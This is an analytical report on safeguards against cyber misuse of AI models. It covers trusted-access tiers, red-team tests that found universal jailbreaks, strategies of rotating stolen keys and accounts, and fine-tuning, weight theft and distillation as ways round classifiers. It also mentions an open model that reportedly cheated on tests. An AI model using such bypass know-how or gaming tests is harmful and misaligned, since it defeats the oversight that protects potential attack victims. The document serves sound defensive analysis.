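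The tiers differ in practice. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Defense Access isn't meant for running attacks, so most of those blocks were correct, but the four successes show what an attacker could gain by getting through a two-day check.

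### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI opened its programme earlier, in February 2026, and aimed it from the start at a wider group than Glasswing's (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with requests about a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites.

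OpenAI set separate limits on writing an exploit and on using it against a live system. In one example, a user asks for a working exploit with documentation. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declines and offers a program that checks whether a system is vulnerable. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live address, the model refuses even the verified defender, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialised testing, carries out the attack and retrieves information from the test machine.

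OpenAI renamed and rearranged the levels in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds offensive testing. By the end of November, OpenAI described them as follows.

| Level | Intended work | Who can apply | Safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Secure coding, code review, patching | No application needed | Standard |
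| Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes | Individuals and organisations | Standard |
| Daybreak Red | Authorised attack tests, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations only | Reduced refusals |

OpenAI reviews an applicant's identity, intended use, level of risk and ability to strengthen the wider security community. The last criterion favours well-known organisations. A contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee access, and approval covers internal work only.

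Blue appears to have narrowed since September, when it greatly increased GPT-6 Astra's success at writing exploits. Blue users now get standard safeguards on that model unless their organisation also has Red, and on the GPT-6.2 models they need Red itself. Independent researchers can still get reduced refusals on some older or smaller models, but not on the strongest ones. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires another approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of customers have it at first.

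### What verification can't establish

A passport or business registration establishes who the user is, but not whether a network's owner has agreed to a given test. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems will approve each test in advance, but this is a promise about future conduct. A dishonest employee of an approved company could use the model to attack a competitor's network, and the request would look much like the rest of the team's work.

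OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* addresses a related problem. OpenAI trained that model to stay within the scope that researchers set, so that an agent testing one server doesn't move on to another company's. This protects outsiders from an agent's mistakes, but not from a user who deliberately sets the wrong scope.

Stolen accounts are easier to deal with. Defense Access currently requires the keys that connect software to the model to expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will stop allowing such keys in that tier. These limits would have seriously hampered the French-speaking activist who spent a month switching between stolen keys. Anthropic also requires approved users to accept data retention, with exceptions for some organisations, so it can keep checking them after they join. By contrast, an exporter using License Exception ACE has to decide about a recipient before the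 item leaves.

### Who is left out

The researcher in Ohio can apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic explicitly extends to independent bug bounty work and vulnerability disclosure. With that access, the researcher can use Mythos to confirm that the router's flaw is real. But developing an exploit requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. The line between confirming a flaw and writing an exploit is often unclear, and a manufacturer that doubts the report will want to see the exploit.

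Small testing firms face awkward requirements. A firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without either, it must be at least a year old, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and supply a client reference or similar evidence. A talented tester who recently set up alone may meet none of these conditions. Red Team approval also doesn't cover work for clients, which is almost all a testing firm does, so the firm needs a separate approval for each service it sells.

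Many of the weakest defenders will never apply to a verification programme. A small water company may have one employee who looks after the computers and has never heard of such programmes. That person could use a finished tool more easily than an unrestricted model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes plans to put Mythos inside other companies' security products. As with Claude Security, the customer can't instruct the model freely, so the host needs to know much less about the customer. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised access to infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

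Foreigners are better off than under the 2015 proposal. Anthropic's published requirements for the two lower tiers include identity documents and evidence of security work, but no nationality test. The Indian and German engineers in Seattle could join their colleagues' account without the deemed-export licences that BIS would have required. Specialized Access is more like a licence, because a European grid operator's attack team has to pass a review in which the US government takes part. The operator may reasonably worry about describing its weak points to a foreign government.

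The delay for defensive work is also shorter, at two days instead of the weeks a licence takes, but that is still too long for a company that discovers an intruder on Saturday night and hasn't already applied. Red Team applicants already wait longer than the two-week target.

In one respect, applicants have less protection than in 2015. BIS let the public comment before its rule took effect, but Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, or apply to another developer.

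## How well safeguards hold against jailbreaks and fine-tuning

An attacker who can't pass a developer's identity checks can still try to jailbreak the public version of the model. Premise 4 is that the safeguards hold against such attempts. Developers claim less than this. Anthropic writes that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and it expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some harmful ones in its models. The premise therefore depends on how much a jailbreak unlocks, how much work it takes to find, and how quickly the host can block it.

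### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

A minor jailbreak only gets through requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks as a safety margin, such as asking Fable 5 to check a router's login code for mistakes. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous kind of help, such as exploits for one type of flaw, and fails on everything else. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, so an attacker can scan a network, write an exploit and move between machines without looking for a new way past the safeguards at each step.

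People call all of these "jailbreaks", which leads to arguments. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. By the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of the model minor, including the Amazon technique behind the US export order. A company has an interest in calling its own failures minor, but outsiders can at least check the claim against the definition.

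The meaning of "universal" has also varied. In an earlier document, Anthropic was most concerned about jailbreaks that extract accurate, detailed answers to most questions in a domain. A jailbreak could meet that standard and still fail at a step a particular attack needs. For an agent that must complete a whole attack, a more relevant test is whether the jailbreak keeps working over a long task.

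### The tests of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including tasks where the model acted as an agent over many turns. Finding it took six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final repair because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the same account and cites the institute as its source.

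OpenAI also ran campaigns with other outside testers and reports that the launch version blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak those campaigns had found and verified. This is good evidence that the repairs worked against known attacks, but weak evidence about new ones.

Two months later, Anthropic reported much better results for Fable 5. Participants in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours on its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside testing organisations had also failed to find one that worked on long agent tasks, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another partner sent the model single harmful requests, some of them using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. This was probably the least demanding of the tests, because developers can prepare for publicly known techniques.

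The six-hour and 1,000-hour figures measure different things, so their ratio does not show that Fable 5 is more than 150 times as hard to break. The six hours came from specialists at a government institute, and the 1,000 hours from bounty participants whose skill Anthropic did not describe. The institute's figure is also the time it took to find one jailbreak, while the bounty participants' failed search gives only a loose lower limit. Suppose a universal jailbreak took bounty participants 330 hours to find on average, which is less than a week of full-time work for ten people. If every hour had the same chance of success, they would still find nothing in 1,000 hours about 5% of the time.

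AISI's tests of both models are the closest thing to a fair comparison. AISI completely broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours and made partial progress toward breaking Fable 5's. This suggests Fable 5's were harder to break, but Anthropic didn't say how long the "brief" test lasted, so the size of the difference is unclear. Some of the difference probably comes from Fable 5's wide safety margin, which also causes extra refusals for honest users.

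Anthropic also tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could restart or rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks, but it didn't make the same claim about the simple ones.

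According to Anthropic, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June, the day before the model became available again. However, the public had had access to it for only three days before the export order took it offline. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from those tests.

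### Newer OpenAI models

OpenAI searched much harder for jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6 in July. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.

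AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary by the security company Penligent. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also did not appear to lower the model's scores on public hacking tests, so an attacker would not have had to accept worse results. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. But AISI's results suggest that the amount of computing spent on a search for jailbreaks is a poor guide to how well the safeguards will hold.

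GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. One of OpenAI's tests uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. If the attacker gets ten attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This scoring is sensible because a real attacker needs only one success. OpenAI also kept some of its automated attackers out of the training, to check that the model could also resist attackers it hadn't been trained against. These tests did not include the production classifiers, so they measured only the model's trained refusals.

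Newer models are not always more resistant to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of OpenAI's system card for the November models, reports that OpenAI found the models' resistance had worsened and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) can't show how well the adjustment worked, because the institute ran those tests with the cyber safeguards off.

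An outside test in biology shows more clearly how the layers behaved. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that, with its biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests from a test about evading biological screening. Earlier OpenAI models had usually refused in that condition. Variants with the full production safeguards refused the task throughout, so the other layers still worked when the trained refusals failed. OpenAI had seen a similar result with GPT-5.5, when expert testers got past the model's biology refusals but a classifier caught the most serious cases. However, the universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 shows that an attack can get past every layer at once.

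### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies have long used a common scoring system to compare the severity of vulnerabilities, but there has been no similar system for jailbreaks. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

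| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
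| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for example if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

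Under that rule, the jailbreak in Anthropic's Log4Shell example would rate CJS-0 today regardless of its scores on the other three axes, even though the model gives the same help it would have given in December 2021.

A jailbreak can therefore get a lower rating without being fixed. That is reasonable for deciding what needs attention today, but it makes the scale less useful for tracking whether safeguards are improving. A developer could report fewer severe jailbreaks each year only because its rivals' models had caught up.

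The discoverability axis also has a weakness, because keeping a jailbreak secret lowers its score but does little to stop another team from finding it. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would score very high on breadth but low on discoverability if the institute kept it secret. But one expert team found the technique in six hours, so another could probably find it too, and a good assessor would have to raise the level to account for that.

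Anthropic plans to base its response to a jailbreak on its severity. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to a power grid, it promises to start putting preliminary measures in place as soon as it confirms the severity. It has also opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

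### How limiting attempts strengthens a leaky filter

An imperfect filter can become much more useful when the host limits how many times an attacker can try. Suppose an attack on a company's routers takes five steps that require the model's help, and a request at any step gets past the filter one time in ten. An attacker with unlimited tries will soon get through a single step. The chance of failing 22 times in a row is 0.9²², or about 10%, so an attacker allowed 22 tries per step gets through any one step about 90% of the time and all five about 60% of the time.

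Now suppose the host closes an account after five failed tries at any step. The chance of getting through one step within five tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The chance of getting through all five steps is 0.41⁵, or about 1%. The filter hasn't improved, but the attacker now needs several successes and has few chances at each.

OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's safeguards to put barriers along the whole chain of steps that leads to severe harm, so an attacker who completes one step can still fail at the next. When an account reaches a certain level of cyber risk, OpenAI may review it, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the account. A business that offers the model to its own customers can attach an identifier to each of them, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

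The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, and real ones often aren't. If the filter detects what the attacker wants however they word it, the twentieth try may fail for the same reason as the first. A universal jailbreak has the opposite effect, because a technique that gets the attacker through the first step also works on the other four. The chance of completing the attack then rises from 1% to 41%, which is why developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks than about narrow ones.

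Attackers can also get around the limit by switching to new accounts. Most attackers would save what they got from one account and continue with the next, which takes about eight accounts on average to complete the attack. An attacker who started over with each account would need about 200 for a 90% chance of completing it. A limit like this would have done little to stop the French-speaking activist who switched between stolen keys for a month, unless the host could tell that the same person was using all the keys.

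### Fine-tuning through a hosted service

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Some developers offer it to customers, who may want a model that writes in their house style or knows their products. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the developer's servers without receiving the weights.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals because it changes the same weights that refusal training adjusted earlier. A customer can do this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident. A model trained on many examples of doing what the user asks may become less inclined to refuse, even if none of the examples is harmful.

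Versions of the same model can respond very differently to the same kinds of request. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web, GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard safeguards completed 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking work, such as developing chains of exploits, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for authorised security work, completed 95%. Differences in the classifiers may account for part of that gap. OpenAI also made the change on purpose, with far more control over the training than a customer has. The weaker refusals that SecureBio found in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example of an accidental change.

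A provider can screen the customer's examples before training and test the fine-tuned model before releasing it to the customer. Screening works better on openly harmful examples than on harmless-looking ones, and testing can miss a weakness that appears only with unusual wording. A more cautious provider can withhold fine-tuning on its strongest models or offer it only to customers it has checked.

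The provider can also keep running its classifiers alongside the fine-tuned model. This is probably the best protection, because the customer's training doesn't change a separate classifier. A text classifier can judge the fine-tuned model's answers as before, though a probe may need retraining. For a model like Fable 5, whose restrictions on exploit writing come almost entirely from outside the model, weaker refusals would do limited damage as long as the classifiers stayed on. This protection is missing when someone fine-tunes downloaded weights on their own computer.

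### Is it enough to make jailbreaks expensive?

Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This is a weaker but more realistic claim than premise 4. Whether it is enough depends on both how long a jailbreak takes to find and how long it keeps working.

If the host repairs every jailbreak after three weeks, slightly longer than Anthropic took to retrain its classifier in June, an attacker who wants access all year needs about 17 jailbreaks. If each takes six hours to find, as with GPT-5.5, the total is about 100 hours, or under three weeks of work for one person. If each takes 330 hours, the total is roughly 5,700 hours, or three people working full time for the year. An intelligence agency or a large ransomware gang would have the resources for either, but a lone criminal without expert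 skills probably couldn't manage even the first.

Three weeks is also optimistic, because in June Anthropic knew about the technique from the start of that period. An attacker who uses a private jailbreak sparingly may keep it working for months. And someone who wants only a single zero-day exploit can use a jailbreak for one afternoon and then work without the model.

On this evidence, premise 4 is too strong as written. AISI repeatedly broke the safeguards on OpenAI's models within hours, and Fable 5's better record comes mostly from tests that Anthropic arranged and reported. The safeguards probably do stop many attackers who lack the skill or patience to find a jailbreak, and unskilled attackers are the ones a strong model would help most. But safeguards that are hard to break protect very little if attackers can get the same help more easily from another model.

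### Repairing a model and recalling a tool

A company hosting a model can fix a jailbreak much faster than the owner of a leaked hacking tool can remove the copies. Anthropic's retraining in June and Fortra's years of takedowns showed this difference. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. After the report, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request on the test, even without the classifiers.

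However, the repair is less complete than a software fix. Once the router's maker adds the missing length check, no overlong username gets through, whatever it contains. A retrained classifier recognises more of the requests it should block, but a variation on the old technique may still get through. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Later training can also reopen an old gap, so OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

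The model's host also has to find out that a jailbreak exists. Investigators can find cracked copies of Cobalt Strike by looking for the servers that control them, without help from the criminals' hosting companies. A jailbreak leaves most of its traces in the logs of the model's host, so if the classifiers miss it and nobody reports it, the host may not know there is anything to fix.

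## Open-weight release

Someone who can't jailbreak Fable 5 can download a different model, so Premise 5 holds only if the models available without safeguards are clearly weaker than those that developers host and protect. Open-weight models are the main threat to this premise. The strongest come from Chinese companies, and they have improved quickly.

### A downloaded model as a shipped tool

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. An attacker who wants the router exploit can copy the weights to a rented server and ask the model for it there. Z.ai never receives the request, so it can't run a classifier on it, compare it with earlier requests or close an account. If Z.ai later trains a version that refuses more requests, the attacker's copy doesn't change. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*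 (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or changed the model.

Z.ai therefore gave up three of the four powers a supplier can keep after delivery: choosing the user, seeing the use and withdrawing the tool. It kept weak control over the task, because refusal training is part of the weights, but whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well those resist jailbreaks. Z.ai also chose the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and that licence puts almost no conditions on use. Fortra, by contrast, has a contract with each licensed Cobalt Strike customer.

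A downloaded model is thus in much the same position as the free edition of Metasploit. It's harder to deal with in one respect, because people can still use it to look for new flaws after a router's owner has installed the fix that stops an existing exploit from working.

An open-weight model like GLM-5.3 is also harder to run than an exploit kit. Its 320 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, fill 320 gigabytes at one byte each, the precision at which CAISI ran the earlier GLM-5.2. That is far too much for a home computer's graphics card but fits on one server with eight data-centre chips. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives a figure of 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, so that model would need about three such servers. A criminal can rent these servers by the hour, but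 needs the money and enough skill to set up the model and connect it to hacking tools. The cloud company also has a record of the customer.

Many people avoid this work by paying a company to host the open model for them. The company could filter requests and ban users, as Anthropic does, but it is not obliged to. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, used GLM-5.3 to develop attacks on the Firefox browser. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that no provider, including Z.ai itself, blocked the researchers. The researchers had described their work as a security exercise, but an attacker could do the same.

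### How far open models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures the gap directly by comparing two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released before them.

AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which covered skills such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking weak encryption. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight required more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

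AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, the easier range that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had never been among the leading models for hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few ranges. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

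AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker would have little reason to pay for a closed model to do work that an open one can do, even if the closed model never refused.

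### Kimi K3 and its successors

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but worse than the leading models. Moonshot offered it as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI tested it and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

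The gap was much wider on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A complete exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best American models wrote complete exploits for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 wrote none.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs on the range, an important result that its average doesn't show. If that rate held, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts might alert somebody at a real company, but The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks or the exploits.

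GLM-5.3 followed a month later. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which the model completed three of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once and refused none. Kimi K3 had been the first open model to complete any of these scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had done so.

In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source programs, code that GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so the model would presumably do worse on a company's private code. Closed models also benefit from memorised code, so this affects estimates of absolute ability more than estimates of the lag between open and closed models.

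The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is from 8 December and covers three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, has real-time antivirus on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The difference could be due to chance. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost at about $42 per successful run.

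In July, AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would match the large jump that closed models made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now matched it, at least on these ranges. AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held" while the models anyone can download have become more capable. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, which the newer GPT-6 Astra had completed.

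| Open model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges (AISI) | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is a little longer, at 6-7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines several tests into one index, on which GLM-5.3 was the top open model. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at only four months.

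### What open models refuse

All these comparisons measure what a model can do with the American developers' outer safeguards switched off. Ordinary users of those hosted models usually get much less help with attacks than the results suggest. For an attacker with no jailbreak or trusted access, the lag may therefore be shorter than four months, and on some tasks an open model may already be the best help available.

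Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, measured models' willingness to help with cyberattacks rather than their ability to do so. They work for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. In September they sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attack work and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The most permissive model, an open one, gave answers that met both criteria to 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the two lowest were under 1%.

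Each prompt was a single message, and the judge did not run any of the code, so 44% isn't the share of attacks that would have worked. An attacker would not necessarily fail the other 56% of the time, because someone with the weights can reword a request as often as they like without anyone counting the attempts, or remove the refusals altogether.

Open models' refusals also depend heavily on wording. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks in which it had to develop an exploit step by step as an agent. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic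 competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison, but the tests by Irregular and Epoch AI support the same conclusion.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to make the model less dangerous by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and users have no hidden skill to restore. The best-known test of this method concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text and were no worse at unrelated tasks, but they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

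Filtering training data is probably harder to apply to hacking. A developer can leave out most papers on dangerous biological viruses and still have a good general model, but a model that can repair memory errors in a router's code has already learned much of what it needs to exploit them. Anthropic had this problem with Opus 5, whose exploit writing improved anyway.

Moonshot tried something similar with an open model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of how it measured and reduced the model's exploit writing unusually frank for a product launch. Six weeks later, AISI found that the model was as good as Mythos 5 at attacking networks and refused nothing. The reduction may still have worked on exploit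 writing, since attackers can often get through a company network using stolen passwords and badly configured machines instead. But if Moonshot hoped to make the model safe to publish, reducing one skill was not enough, because the model could still help attackers a great deal.

Another approach tries to protect the refusals themselves. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to restore a forbidden skill, and adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning fails. Early results looked promising, but Qi and colleagues re-examined two of the leading methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and found that modest changes to the fine-tuning defeated them. The developer has to prepare for every way of retraining the model, because an attacker needs to find only one that works. Uren (2026), in *Knives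 Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, mentions research from May in which researchers quickly and easily removed open models' safeguards.

Staged release delays publication of a model's weights without changing the model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, and Moonshot left 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and the planned release of its weights. The delay lets outsiders evaluate a model while the developer can still change its plans, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. It also gives defenders a short head start. Two weeks is enough for a browser maker to ship a fix for a flaw the model finds, but a router maker might need that long just to confirm that the flaw exists.

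None of these methods gives an open model's developer nearly as much control as a host has. Filtering may make an attacker's work slower and more expensive, especially if several developers do it. But the developer can't correct a mistake once the weights are public, so a method has to work against all future attacks as well as current ones.

### Theft of weights

If someone steals a hosted model's weights, they can run it like a downloaded model, without the classifiers. They get the strongest model at once instead of waiting for an open model to catch up.

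*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the machines that run the model. People who legitimately have a copy of the weights can also leak them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Trusted access programmes avoid this problem because they don't hand out the weights.

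The size of the weight files makes them a little harder to steal. At one byte per parameter, a model as large as Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes, which takes about six hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes 26 days, and the security team has a much better chance of noticing. The limit does not stop an insider who can carry the weights out on a disk.

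An intelligence agency that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, so most companies would face no new attackers. But someone else could then steal the agency's copy, as an intruder stole Hacking Team's spyware and exploits.

### Distillation

A rival company can distill a hosted model without a break-in by training its own model on enough of the hosted model's answers. Long worked solutions are especially useful because they show how the stronger model solves a problem. The new model gains some of the original's ability but none of its classifiers, and the rival company decides what the new model will refuse.

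The Atlantic Council reports that in June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the US Senate's banking committee, accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. That averages roughly 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the host would have had to link the accounts to notice the operation. The allegations come from a competitor, but OpenAI also suspended users affiliated with Alibaba that month over suspected distillation.

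It's less clear how much distillation explains how quickly open models are catching up. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. Uren notes two sceptics, Dean Ball of OpenAI and the researcher Nathan Lambert. Ball doubted that distillation could account for Kimi K3's performance, although OpenAI would benefit if people believed it did. Lambert thinks the technique is becoming less important as training methods change.

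The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit the accusations that its developer copied American models. American hosts block most requests for exploits, so a company copying their models would collect plenty of good programming examples but very few exploits. Epoch AI also reports a longer lag for hacking than for general ability, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, misuse classifiers also slow the spread of hacking skill to rival models, a benefit that developers seldom mention.

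The evidence for this is thin, because a company that put less effort into training its models to hack would show the same pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges only a few months later, after Moonshot had put much more computing power into reinforcement learning. In this method, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, so a developer can use it to teach hacking without anyone else's answers.
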